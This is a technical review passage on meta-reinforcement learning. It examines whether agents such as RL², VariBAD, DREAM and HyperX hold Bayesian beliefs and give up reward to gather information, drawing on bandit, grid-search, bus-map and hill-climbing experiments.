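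Averaged over ten training runs per task, the networks earned almost exactly as much reward as the Gittins player. They started from different random weights and behaved differently early in training, but later converged on much the same behaviour. The networks learned some parts of the block before others. These results fit Ortega and colleagues' argument that training settles at the Bayes-optimal policy.

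The match in reward is weaker evidence than it looks that the network gives up reward to gain information. The ten-pull scores from Duan and colleagues suggest that greedy play also comes close to the optimum in blocks this short. The comparison ignored the sign of the reward difference, so a network that did slightly better than the Gittins player by exploiting sooner would have counted as slightly different from it. The Gittins index ignores how many pulls are left, so matching it cannot show that the network takes the horizon into account.

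Comparing the players' memories is more informative. In a two-armed bandit that pays 0 or 1, an optimal player needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm, while the network's memory consisted of 512 numbers. Mikulik and colleagues reduced these to their main directions of variation, then trained one small network to translate them into the optimal player's counts and another to do the reverse. They fed both players the same pulls and rewards, and checked whether each translated memory matched the real one and whether a player acting from the translated memory earned the same reward.

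The first check is easy to pass, since even untrained networks had memories that translated well into counts. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network gives nearly every history a distinct trace, so a good enough translator can recover the counts. So a network may not use a belief that a researcher can read out of its memory. The reward check is harder because the network's choices must also fit the belief. Trained networks passed both checks when the optimal player acted from their translated memories, but less reliably when the networks acted from the optimal player's translated counts.

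The trained network's memory therefore contains the evidence that a Bayes-optimal player needs, and its choices earn about as much reward as that player's. These results don't show how the network gets from evidence to choice. A fixed rule that assigns an arm to every set of counts would produce the same results, and could be detected only by changing something like the number of pulls left while keeping the evidence the same.

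### Other attempts to find a belief inside the network

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, tested indirectly whether an RL² agent holds a belief about its task. They compared it with an agent whose memory they wiped after every episode, but to which they gave the task's identity from the second episode on. They reasoned that if the two behaved alike, the RL² agent must be carrying a belief about the task from one episode to the next.

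In their bandit, one arm always paid 1 and the other always paid 0. Both agents averaged a total reward of 9.5 over ten pulls, the highest possible average when the first pull is a guess. In a corridor with a goal at one end, both agents searched for the goal during the first episode and walked straight to it in the second.

Alver and Precup conclude that the network's activity acts as a belief state. Their tasks support a narrower conclusion, because one pull, or one visit to the goal, reveals which of the two tasks the agent faces. After that, the network only has to remember the answer, so the experiment cannot show that it handles partial evidence. Neither agent had to give up immediate reward for information, since the two arms looked equally good at the start and searching the corridor was also the way to reach the reward.

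In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) measured partial beliefs directly in a related kind of agent, a recurrent network that learns the value of each action when it can't observe the full state. During training, the network's memory came to carry more information about the correct belief over the hidden variables that mattered for acting well, and less about the belief over irrelevant ones. Agents whose memory better reflected the correct belief also tended to get more reward. This partly answers the worry about reservoirs, because a network that merely stored everything would not be expected to lose the irrelevant information.

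Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the translation test on a wider range of tasks. They compared RL² with an agent in which one part of the network learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and another learned to act on the resulting summary. On ordinary two-armed bandits, both agents came close to the best possible reward. The predictive agent's memory was much closer to the optimal player's counts, so an agent can evidently play well without representing those counts closely.

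This difference affected the agents' behaviour in the eleven-arm bandit from the previous section. Kuo and colleagues gave the payoff as a plain number, without the separate input for each value that had made it easier to decode. The RL² agent still learned to pull arm 11 first but did not consistently use the information it gained, while the predictive agent learned the optimal policy. An agent can thus give up reward for information and then not fully use it. Reward training could still favour that first pull because, in the original five-pull version, pulling arm 11 first beats searching the ordinary arms as long as the agent hits the target on the next pull more than about 40% of the time, even if it never corrects a miss.

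Kuo and colleagues also used the Tiger task, in which an agent can open one of two doors or listen for a clue about which one hides a tiger and which hides treasure. The reward is 10 for opening the treasure door, −100 for opening the tiger door and −1 for listening. Until the agent is 90% sure where the tiger is, listening has a higher expected immediate reward than opening a door, so even a greedy agent would listen. Near-optimal scores on Tiger, which both agents reached in the easier versions, are therefore poor evidence that an agent gives up immediate reward to gather information.

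An agent can also score well without properly Bayesian beliefs. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested transformers that learn from examples of the best action, without reward training. In theory, enough examples should turn such a model into a Thompson sampler. It should then respond identically to two histories with the same wins and losses in a different order. If it continues playing with rewards generated from its own predictions, its probability of choosing each arm should, on average, stay the same.

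The models broke both rules across several kinds of bandit, even where their performance closely matched that of Thompson sampling, and designing the model to be indifferent to order did not fix this. Chen and colleagues' tests show that the deviations are systematic, but not that they are large. Only the rule about order also applies to a Bayes-optimal player, because that player's choices can change abruptly when a different arm becomes the best one to pull.

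### Changing the horizon while the evidence stays the same

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, ran the kind of test missing from the bandit studies. Their transformer had to name a hidden target, either immediately or after calling tools that returned noisy clues. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, reduced by every call. The prompt gave the starting probabilities, the reliability of each tool, how much each tool reduced the reward, and the number of calls and budget remaining. All of these varied from block to block, so the transformer could not rely on a fixed sequence of actions.

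Wu and colleagues trained some models only on the final reward and others on a reward for the immediate progress made by each call. A simple decoder could read the correct belief from both kinds of model almost equally well, with normalised errors of 0.021 and 0.024, but their decisions were very different. The models were compared on 1,024 histories where the exact Bayes-optimal choice differed from that of a knowledge-gradient rule, which looks only one call ahead. Models trained on final reward made the Bayes-optimal choice in 88.7% of these histories. Models trained on immediate progress did so in 11.4%, and made the same choice as the knowledge-gradient rule in 86.5%.

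The researchers then raised the number of calls remaining from two to four, leaving the evidence, the costs and the currently available actions unchanged. They picked histories in which the extra calls affected optimal play. The optimal player's choice probabilities, slightly smoothed for the comparison, shifted by about 20 percentage points in total. The probabilities shifted by about 19 points for the models trained on final reward and by only 2 for those trained on immediate progress.

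Both kinds of model held a good belief and bought clues, but only the models trained on final reward adjusted their purchases to how useful the clues could still be. That is much better evidence of instrumental information-seeking than a high score or a readable belief. The same difference in decision rules appeared when Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on versions of the task written in words. But these were small problems in which the prompt supplied every probability, and a rule that looks two calls ahead described the models trained on final reward almost as well as full planning did. It is still unknown whether the networks look ahead at all and, if so, how far.

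## VariBAD's search for a hidden goal in a dark grid

In navigation tasks, the same actions often provide information and lead to reward, whereas in a bandit the informative arm may earn less than another arm. An agent looking for a hidden goal has to visit places to find out whether the goal is there, and visiting the right place also earns the reward. It can therefore search systematically without giving up any reward.

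The best-studied example comes from *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a meta-RL method of the same name, short for variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL. A longer journal version (Zintgraf, Schulze and colleagues, 2021) added more experiments.

### How VariBAD forms a belief

VariBAD uses three networks and trains the agent's belief about its task separately from its behaviour. An RL² agent forms any such belief inside a network trained only on reward.

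The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the states, actions and rewards of the task block so far. After every step it outputs a mean and a variance for each of a few numbers, together called m, that represent the task. These numbers have no preassigned meaning. The decoder, which is used only in training, takes a value of m drawn from the encoder's distribution and predicts the rewards and state changes of the whole block, including steps the encoder has not yet processed. Those later steps are available because training uses recorded blocks. The policy picks an action based on the current state and the encoder's means and variances.

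Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[J + \lambda \sum_{t}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q_t(m)}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_t \,\|\, q_{t-1}\big)\Big)\right]$$

where J is the expected task reward over the block, τ is the whole block, and q_t is the encoder's belief after step t. The log term is high when the decoder can predict the block well from that belief. The KL term measures how far the belief has moved since the previous step, and subtracting it discourages changes that do not improve the predictions. The sum covers every step, so the encoder learns to produce a usable belief after one observation as well as after fifty. The constant λ weights prediction against reward.

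In practice, Zintgraf and colleagues used separate optimisers and did not let the reinforcement learning loss change the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to form its belief only through prediction. The policy is trained on task reward, with no bonus for actions that make the task easier to predict.

Predicting later steps forces the encoder to represent uncertainty. Until the agent finds the goal, blocks with different goals can share the same history. The decoder cannot tell which unvisited cell holds the goal, so its best prediction for each is the probability that the goal is there, given the cells already ruled out. When the experimenters trained the decoder on past steps only, it predicted almost no reward anywhere until the agent found the goal, and the agent collected less reward. When they trained it on future steps only, it wrongly predicted reward in some cells the agent had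 already checked, because the agent rarely revisited them and the error went uncorrected. That agent still performed well, so a good search does not require an accurate belief about every cell. The predictive agent that Kuo and colleagues tested on bandits has a similar division between learning to predict and learning to act.

### Searching a five-by-five grid

Zintgraf and colleagues put the agent in the bottom-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid with a goal it could not see. The goal could be anywhere except around the start. At each step the agent moved one cell or stayed put, earning −0.1 for each step on an empty cell and +1 for each step on the goal. Each episode lasted 15 steps, and the agent then went back to the start. Training maximised reward over four episodes, or 60 steps, with the goal in the same place throughout. The test ran for six episodes, also with a fixed goal.

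The trained agent moved through unvisited cells until it found the goal, stayed there, and returned to it in later episodes. The decoder's predictions reflect the agent's belief about where the goal was. Before the search, the decoder predicted some chance of reward in every possible goal cell, and this fell to zero for each cell the agent visited and found empty. Once the agent found the goal, the predictions matched the true rewards and the variance of m dropped close to zero.

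Over 20 training runs, VariBAD's average return came close to that of the Bayes-optimal player. From the third episode on, it matched the return of an agent that knew where the goal was, one episode later than the Bayes-optimal player does. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, puts VariBAD's largest shortfall at 14%. Four of the 20 runs learned the Bayes-optimal solution exactly. None of the 20 RL² runs did, although they also came close.

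The grid's layout lets a player perform perfectly by the second episode. If the excluded cells are the start and the three cells touching it, the goal has 21 possible positions. The first step must enter an excluded cell, but each of the other 14 steps can check a new position. A well-chosen route leaves seven positions unchecked, all on one shortest path along two edges of the grid. By following that path in the second episode, the player reaches the goal as quickly as if it had known the position. Most VariBAD runs did not achieve this because the cells they left for the second episode did not all lie on one shortest path.

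### Why the search gives up no reward

Suppose the agent is next to an unchecked cell and the goal could still be in any of 21 positions. Stepping onto that cell has an expected immediate reward of (1 − 20 × 0.1)/21, or about −0.05. Staying put, or stepping onto a cell it knows to be empty, gives −0.1. The informative action therefore also has the highest expected immediate reward. If no unchecked cell is adjacent, every action gives −0.1, so walking towards one gives up no immediate reward.

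The same holds over a whole episode. An agent that stood still for the first episode would earn −1.5, one on the efficient route would earn 4.0 on average, and one that knew the goal's position would earn 11.1. Searching therefore raises the agent's reward in the same episode. The efficient route also requires no trade-off between reward in the first episode and reward in the second, because no other route checks positions faster. Anyone who looked only for early losses would find none and could wrongly conclude that the agent was not seeking information.

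Many studies of transformer agents use a larger version called Darkroom. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) describes its standard form: a 10 × 10 grid, episodes of 100 steps, and a reward of 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere. As in the smaller version, moving through empty cells earns the same reward as standing still.

Making the search reduce immediate reward would take only a small change, such as penalizing moves but not waiting. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a Darkroom in which some moves incur a cost and each episode has a limited budget for it. The probability of trying a new move rises from 0.1 with no budget left to 1 with the largest budget. But this rule is part of a hand-written teacher that generates the training data, so it isn't evidence that training on reward would produce the same caution.

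### Posterior sampling follows one guess at a time

An agent that navigates by posterior sampling draws one possible goal from its belief, takes the shortest route there, rules out the cells it finds empty, and draws again. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013) proved limits on how much reward this method loses while learning.

In the 5 × 5 grid, posterior sampling took six episodes to match an agent that knew the goal. If the posterior-sampling agent guesses one position per episode and walks directly to it, its first walk checks at most 3.6 possible positions on average, compared with 14 on the efficient route. Later walks start from the same corner and cross cells the agent has already ruled out.

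A posterior-sampling agent can have the same belief as a Bayes-optimal one after the same observations, but it uses that belief differently. It heads for a cell because the goal might be there, without considering how many other positions the trip would rule out. Its search is still directed, because it never picks a destination it knows to be empty. Neither agent gives up known reward to gather information, so the amount of reward given up cannot distinguish them.

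Trained agents showed the same contrast on a task with a point-shaped robot. The goal lay somewhere on a semicircle of radius 1, and the robot received reward only within 0.2 of it. VariBAD moved along the arc until it found the goal. PEARL, a meta-RL method that works much like posterior sampling, pursued one guessed goal per episode. Each guess covers about 0.4 of an arc 3.14 long, so checking the whole arc takes at least eight guesses. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) reports training PEARL for this kind of search with denser rewards because sparse ones made training extremely difficult.

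### Continuous control

Zintgraf and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to work out a running direction, a speed or a target. VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode, while PEARL began to do well only in the third. When the task was to run left, PEARL's robot could spend its first two episodes running the wrong way. These tasks give reward at every step, so the agent can identify the task from a few actions and has little to search for.

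In Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, VariBAD reached hidden targets and pushed objects to them every time, starting with the first episode. On a harder task, picking up an object and placing it, the agent learned something in only 6 of 20 training runs. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the agents in the other runs explored too little during training, a problem that a later method, HyperX, addresses. Even a search that gives up no reward is hard to learn if the agent never comes across the reward in training.

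The grid result may not extend to harder kinds of exploration. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that agents such as RL² may struggle when exploring takes many steps and requires quite different behavior from exploiting. In the grid, exploring and exploiting both mean walking to cells that might hold the goal. On later tasks where exploring lowers early reward, VariBAD failed to learn to explore.

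### Measuring search when nothing is paid

When a search gives up no reward, the evidence that it is directed has to come from its efficiency. The simplest measure is the share of steps, before the agent finds the goal, that return to places it has already checked. *IntentNav* (2026), which studies agents that look for objects in indoor scenes, counts a step as a redundant revisit only if it adds nothing to the explored area and brings the agent within 0.3 metres of an earlier position. Some revisits are unavoidable, such as those on the way out of a dead end, so the agent's share should be compared with that of the best route through the same space.

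An agent can also avoid revisits by giving up early. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), models explore an image of a handwritten digit that they can only partly see. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stopped after an average of 3.5 moves and had covered 57.7% of the digit when all its earlier views were available. It made 6.2 moves and covered 71.7% when a grid map replaced those views. GPT-5.6 Terra had the opposite problem on a harder level, averaging 61.4 moves with a revisit rate of 46.1%. A second measure, path efficiency, helps in both cases by comparing the number of steps an agent takes to find the goal, or to check a given number of positions, with the fewest possible.

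The third measure is how much each step changes the correct belief. With n equally likely positions left, checking one gives on average

$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-1}{n}\log_2(n-1)$$

bits of information about where the goal is. That is 0.28 bits with 21 positions left and 1 bit with two left, while a revisit gives none. In the small grid this adds little to counting revisits, because all unchecked cells are equally informative. It becomes useful when some positions are likelier than others, or when one viewpoint reveals a whole room. Experimenters should calculate it from the task's true probabilities. VariBAD's own variance rose slightly before the agent found the goal, even though the agent was ruling out cells.

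A random walker would do badly on all three measures, but a good score does not prove that a belief guides the search. Every step gives the same reward of −0.1 until the agent finds the goal, so a deterministic agent searches along the same route in every block. If that route never crosses itself, the agent could follow it without memory by taking a fixed direction from each cell. Habit could therefore explain the whole first episode, as it could the first pull in the eleven-arm bandit.

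The second episode is better evidence. The agent starts from the same corner, but it goes to the goal if it found the goal in the first episode and to unchecked cells if it did not. VariBAD's policy receives information about the past only through the encoder, so this difference must come from the belief. A stronger test would feed the encoder a history in which certain cells were already found empty, then check whether the agent skipped them.

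Efficient search also does not show why the agent seeks information. An agent rewarded only for seeing new cells would avoid revisits too, but after finding the goal it would leave to look at unseen cells. A reward-seeking agent should stay, as VariBAD did, because leaving gives up 1.1 in reward per step and cannot lead to anything better.

### Recent agents in larger searches

In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained agents to find a goal in a 7 × 7 maze, at least ten steps from the start. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, which ended the episode. Each block consisted of ten episodes of up to 500 steps. METTA combines two kinds of memory. Within an episode, a small network changes its weights by gradient steps as observations arrive, then resets when the episode ends. Across episodes, the agent keeps a short summary of each one. All other weights stay fixed at test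 time.

As training progressed, METTA covered more of the maze in its first episode and took more direct paths to the goal in later ones. Najar and colleagues compared METTA with two transformer agents, TrMRL and ECET. They measured the overlap between consecutive episodes by dividing the number of cells visited in both by the number visited in either.

| Agent | Share of maze covered | Overlap between episodes | Steps per episode |
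|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |

An overlap of 1 means that TrMRL visited the same cells in every episode, whatever it had found before. METTA's figures are harder to interpret because they combine episodes before and after the agent first reached the goal. High overlap is a fault only before the first success, since an agent that knows where the goal is should repeat its route. Separate averages for the two periods would be much clearer.

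Removing parts of METTA's memory gives more direct evidence that its success in the maze depends on memory. Test success fell sharply when the experimenters switched off the weight changes within episodes, and agents without the episode summaries learned much more slowly. These tests do not distinguish remembering where it has searched from remembering where the goal is.

Najar and colleagues report no first-episode return for the maze, so their results cannot show that the agent gives up early reward to gather information. The agent is also unlikely to do so, because it earns nothing until it reaches the goal, and a broad search is a sensible way to get there.

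Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, studied the same question in language models. They trained the models on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, with three attempts per game and a reward for each success, then tested them on a maze with a hidden goal, which was not among the training games. After failing the first attempt, the trained Qwen3-8B model visited 4.69 new positions on average in the second, compared with 1.64 for the original model. A version trained on single attempts visited 4.11, although its training never rewarded it for gathering information for a later attempt, so most of the increase in exploration does not depend on training across attempts. Training across attempts did raise the third-attempt success rate to 55%, compared with 45% for the single-attempt version and 22% for the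 original.

Lin and colleagues also found that first-attempt success could fall with the larger 14B model, while third-attempt success rose. They suggest that larger models may use the first attempt more for gathering information. Among these searches, this result comes closest to showing a model giving up immediate reward for information, but the evidence is weak. For this comparison they chose the version of each model with the best third-attempt success, which could favour versions that happened to do badly on the first attempt. A worse first attempt also counts as giving up reward for information only if the model learns more from it.

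In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues largely let the designer decide whether the agent explores. Their agent, MetaBFM, combines meta-RL with zero-shot reinforcement learning, which trains an agent without task rewards so that it can later pursue a new reward function without further training. The designer can change a setting, α, between episodes. In one mode, a high α makes the agent pursue a reward for novelty, and α = 0 makes it exploit what it has learned about the task.

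They tested this in ColorGrid, where each cell has a hidden payoff between −10 and 10 and a scrambled display hides the agent's true position. Exploring can reduce reward, because an agent on a good cell loses that cell's payoff when it leaves. When rewards were sparse, exploring with a high α and then exploiting the results worked better than keeping α at 0. Grigsby and colleagues plot performance across six episodes, but a low return in the early ones would reflect the designer's choice of α rather than show that the agent had learned from task reward when information was worth the loss.

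In robot-arm tests, MetaBFM's exploration mode kept moving the gripper into new regions in every episode, while its reward-following mode mostly repeated the first attempt. The exploration mode would score well on measures of coverage and revisits, but the novelty reward is enough to explain that behaviour, whether or not the new regions help with the task.

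## DREAM's detours to read a map or a sign

When an agent searches a dark grid, any step that checks a cell might also land on the goal. A trip to read a map, by contrast, takes time and earns no reward, so it helps only an agent that can use what the map shows. In *Explore then Execute* (2020), Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues built several tasks around detours like this, along with an agent called DREAM that learns to make them. Their 2021 paper, *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation in Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, revised some of the tasks.

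Each task block in these experiments starts with an exploration episode, which the agent may end early. Execution episodes follow, and only their rewards count towards the score. Liu and colleagues tested the agents with one episode of each kind.

### Buses, fridges and a sign

The bus task takes place on a small grid, with a goal in one of four corners. Four coloured buses each carry the agent to a spot near a different corner. Their destinations stay fixed within a block but change between blocks, with 24 possible arrangements. Four grey buses lead to other places and never help. An episode lasts at most 20 steps. The agent receives a reward of -0.1 for each step until it reaches the goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent without information about the buses can still walk to the goal, but it takes more steps.

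Another version adds a map. When the agent touches the map, it receives an extra input, a number that identifies the current arrangement of the buses. The map is useless until the agent has learned which arrangement each number stands for.

In the cooking task, three fridges each hold one of four ingredients, and the agent can find out which only by picking one up. A recipe names two ingredients to put in a pot in a given order. The agent earns a reward of 0.25 for each of the four stages (picking up and placing each ingredient), and loses 0.25 for picking up a wrong ingredient and 0.1 for every step. Liu and colleagues trained on 63 of the 64 possible kitchens and kept one for testing.

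In the hardest task, the agent sees a 3D room through camera images. The instruction specifies the shape of the object to collect, but the colour is written on a sign behind a barrier. The right object gives a reward of 1, a wrong one gives −1, and there is no penalty for steps. With three colours, guessing has an expected reward of −1/3, so an agent that hasn't read the sign does best by touching nothing.

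Liu and colleagues compared DREAM with E-RL², IMPORT and VariBAD, three agents that use the same reward to learn both how to explore and how to use what they find. E-RL² is a variant of RL² whose training ignores rewards from the exploration episode. IMPORT is a recurrent agent that, in every other training block, gets a label identifying the current problem in place of its own memory. The returns below are for the execution episode, and the cooking figures come from a workshop version by Liu and colleagues.

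| Task | DREAM | E-RL² | IMPORT | VariBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses | Optimal | Same as with no exploration | Same as with no exploration | Same as with no exploration, after about three times as much training |
| Map | 0.8 (optimal) | Same as with no exploration | Same as with no exploration | Same as with no exploration, after about three times as much training |
| Cooking | 0.46 (near-optimal) | 0.12 | Worse than E-RL² | Slow to learn |
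| Sign | Near-optimal | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

The returns in the cooking result differ by 0.34, which is about what an agent loses by picking up one wrong ingredient and taking one extra step. Liu and colleagues describe this as a 3.8-fold difference, but the ratio means little because the returns include a penalty for each step and could as easily have been negative.

The agents' behaviour is more informative than their scores. DREAM rode three of the four coloured buses, which is enough to work out where the fourth goes, and ignored the grey ones. When a map was available, it went to the map and then ended the episode, although in one run shown by Liu and colleagues it also took an unnecessary bus ride. E-RL² and IMPORT ended the exploration episode of the bus task immediately and then walked to the goal. In the kitchen, DREAM checked every fridge, while E-RL² and IMPORT checked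 only one. DREAM also walked round the barrier to read the sign.

Ending the episode immediately is reasonable for an agent that can't use what it would find. All the agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so each extra step of exploration slightly reduced the value of future reward.

### The coupling problem

The only drawback of exploring for the E-RL² agent was that slight delay, yet it still did not learn to explore. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to what they call the coupling problem. Training reinforces a trip to the map only if the agent then does better, which requires that it can already read the map. But it can learn to read the map only from blocks in which it went there. Early in training the agent has learned neither to visit the map nor to read it, so a trip there leads to the same poor result as any other opening and is not reinforced.

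The DREAM paper isolates the problem in a bandit with |A| actions and two pulls, the first of which is for exploration and gives no reward. Only one action, a\*, reveals which action will give a reward of 1 on the second pull. This is close to the bandit with arm 11, except that taking the informative action doesn't mean giving up any immediate reward.

A simple tabular version of RL² estimates the value of each first pull from how well the second pull has gone after it. Until the agent learns what the messages from a\* mean, it rates a\* no higher than the other actions and chooses it only when acting randomly. If it acts randomly on a fraction ε of its pulls, it tries a\* about once every |A|/ε blocks, or once every 80 blocks with eight actions and ε = 0.1. Learning speeds up once the agent rates a\* above the other actions, but reaching that point takes many blocks.

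Liu and colleagues prove how large the delay is for an agent that acts at random during training. To learn one message, the agent has to face the right problem, pull a\* and then pick the matching action. With as many problems as actions, each of these has a probability of 1/|A|, so all three occur together once in |A|³ blocks on average. Collecting all the messages takes on the order of |A|³ log |A| blocks. DREAM only has to learn that a\* identifies the problem, which it can do whatever the agent picks on the second pull, so it needs on the order of |A| log |A| blocks. Ignoring constants, that is fewer by a factor of |A|², or 64 with eight actions.

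Stanford's lecture *Exploration & Meta-Exploration* gives a smaller figure for RL², |A|² log |A|. The two figures are compatible because both are lower bounds. The proof also requires a\* to be so far ahead that no later run of luck could make another action look better, though an agent could settle on a\* well before that.

The gap grows quickly when the informative act takes several steps. If the agent needs a particular sequence of H actions to get the message and another to use it, |A| becomes |A|^H throughout. With four actions and sequences of five, the factor is 4^10, or about a million. A neural network that generalises between similar situations should do better than a table, so these numbers don't predict how long E-RL² would need in the bus task. But they help explain why Wang and colleagues' agent learned to use arm 11 while E-RL² never learned to use the map. It took one pull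 to try arm 11 and one more to exploit what it revealed, so an agent choosing at random did both fairly often.

In the kitchen, IMPORT cooked successfully when it had the problem's label, but failed on many recipes when it had to rely on its own memory. So it had learned to cook, which should have made exploring worthwhile. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network represented the label and its own experience too differently for skill learned with the label to carry over. An agent may need to learn how to use what it finds by exploring, as well as how to explore and how to do the task.

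### How DREAM learns the two parts separately

DREAM breaks the circle with the help of the problem's label, an arbitrary identifier that is available in training but not in testing. The agent first learns to do the task as if it had already explored. An encoder turns the label μ into a short code z, and the execution policy acts on the code. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(z;\mu)\right] - \lambda\, I(z;\mu)$$

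where V is the return in the execution episode, I(z; μ) measures how much the code reveals about the label, and λ sets the balance. In practice, DREAM adds a fixed amount of noise to each code and penalises codes for being far from zero. Two problems stay distinguishable only if their codes are far enough apart to stand out from the noise, and the penalty makes that distance costly. The encoder therefore keeps a distinction between problems only if it raises reward. Where the coloured buses go is worth encoding, but where the grey ones go is not.

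DREAM also trains a separate exploration policy, whose reward at each step is

$$r_t = \log q(z \mid \tau_{0:t}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_{0:t-1}) - c$$

Here τ is the exploration episode up to the given step, and q is a decoder that guesses the code from that history. The agent gets reward when a step makes the correct code easier to guess, minus a small penalty c for every step. The penalty was 0.01 in the grid tasks and zero in the 3D room. Because this reward doesn't depend on how well the agent does the task, a trip to the map can be rewarded before the agent has learned to use the buses. In testing, the decoder's guess replaces the code. Liu and colleagues also train the execution policy on these guesses in every other block, so that it adapts to them.

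The bus task shows how the exploration reward works. An agent that doesn't know which of the 24 arrangements it faces lacks log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of information. The first ride on a coloured bus supplies 2 bits, the second 1.6 and the third 1. A fourth ride supplies none and still incurs the charge, so the policy should stop after three. The map supplies all 4.6 bits at once. (DREAM's actual reward is the reduction in squared distance between the decoder's guess and the correct code, which need not match these numbers exactly.)

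The grey buses also have 24 arrangements, so learning where they go gives another 4.6 bits of information about the label. An agent rewarded for identifying the label would have as much reason to ride them as to ride the coloured ones. When Liu and colleagues removed the penalty on information in the code, DREAM rode the grey buses, ran out of time for the coloured ones and scored lower.

Liu and colleagues prove that optimising the two parts separately gives the same return as knowing the problem from the start, provided the networks are flexible enough and the exploration episode is long enough. If the episode is too short for the agent to learn everything it needs, DREAM favours the information that reveals most about the code, even if other information would raise later reward more. DREAM also needs labels in training, but a problem can have more than one. It still scored 0.8 in the map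 task when each problem had three different labels, assigned at random.

### Why posterior sampling never reads the map

Liu and colleagues also calculated the best return that posterior sampling could achieve with a perfect belief and the best policy for every problem. Even this return fell short of the optimum. As in the bandit with arm 11, posterior sampling takes only actions that would be best in some possible problem. When the agent already knows where the buses go, the best policy is to ride the one that stops near the goal without visiting the map. Likewise, the best policy for a room whose sign reads "blue" is to go straight to the blue object.

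The method still learns from where its bus ends up, but one ride supplies only 2 of the 4.6 missing bits of information and leaves six arrangements possible.

### Whether DREAM pays for its information

Under the task's reward rule, a six-step detour to the map would reduce the reward by 0.6. DREAM's exploration policy is not trained on that rule, so the detour is a sacrifice only if an observer applies the rule to the exploration episode. The policy is instead rewarded for the information it gains, minus a penalty c, and the score excludes whatever happens in the exploration episode. In the 2020 version, the agent had no instruction to follow in that episode, so it had no goal reward to give up.

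Changing the environment's penalty for exploration steps would therefore not change the behaviour. The exploration policy's reward for visiting the map would be the same if each step were penalised by 10 instead of 0.1. It would also be the same whether one execution episode followed or a hundred, because the number of later episodes doesn't enter that reward. The separate penalty c does discourage exploration steps, but the designer sets it, and Liu and colleagues found near-optimal returns with c at 0, 0.01 and 0.1.

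DREAM is still selective about what it learns. Unlike an agent that seeks novelty, it ignores the grey buses, because knowing about them would not raise its return. A Bayes-optimal agent would weigh the usefulness of information against the reward given up to get it. DREAM's training accounts for the usefulness but not for the lost reward. DREAM therefore shows that an agent can seek information to serve a goal without being willing to give up reward for it.

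A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes using DREAM when the rewards of the first episode count. The agent ignores those rewards, explores, and tries to make up the loss later, which according to the post "works surprisingly well". The early loss may well be worthwhile, but the designer has decided in advance that the agent will explore first, however large the loss turns out to be.

Researchers at Stanford later used the same approach to train agents whose only task is to find information. The agents play computer games written by students and look for programming errors. According to the Stanford lecture, an automatic grader built this way made grading in one course 44% faster and 6% more accurate.

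### A hill that costs something to climb

Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, tested a detour where the reward given up does count against the agent. Their agent, HyperX, extends VariBAD and is designed to maximise reward from the first step.

A treasure is hidden in tall grass somewhere on a circle of radius 1, with a hill of radius 0.5 in the middle. The agent starts at the bottom of the circle and has 100 steps, each of which can move it up to 0.1 along each axis. A step within 0.1 of the treasure gives a reward of 10, and the agent can stay there and keep collecting it. Any other step on or inside the circle gives −5, except on the hill, where the reward falls linearly from −5 at the foot to −5.5 at the top. The agent can see the treasure's coordinates when it is within 0.1 of the top.

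Climbing carries a small extra penalty, about 2 in total for a trip over the hill. The climber also gives up a larger amount, the chance of finding the treasure in the meantime by walking round the circle. At full speed, a lap takes a little under 60 steps, so a walker needs about 28 on average to find the treasure, while a climber needs about 18. Each step at the treasure earns 15 more than a step elsewhere, so climbing gains roughly 150 over the block.

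Despite this, VariBAD and RL² did not learn to climb in any of ten training runs. Neither did Humplik and colleagues' method, which uses the treasure's true position during training to learn its beliefs. All three walked round the circle until they found the treasure. HyperX learned to climb, look and go straight to the treasure in all ten runs.

The coupling problem explains the failure better than the hill's penalty does. Early in training, an agent at the top of the hill sees two numbers it can't interpret, so it learns only that being there carries a slightly larger penalty. The penalty can't be the main obstacle, because climbing would still have been the better strategy even if the penalty had been dozens of times larger.

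HyperX adds two temporary bonuses during training. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar combinations of its situation and its belief about the task, and a prediction-error bonus rewards it for reaching places where its model still predicts rewards or observations badly. With only the prediction-error bonus, seven of the ten runs learned to climb the hill. The agent trained with only the novelty bonus learned to walk round the circle, because its beliefs were meaningless at first and it stopped exploring the hill before they improved.

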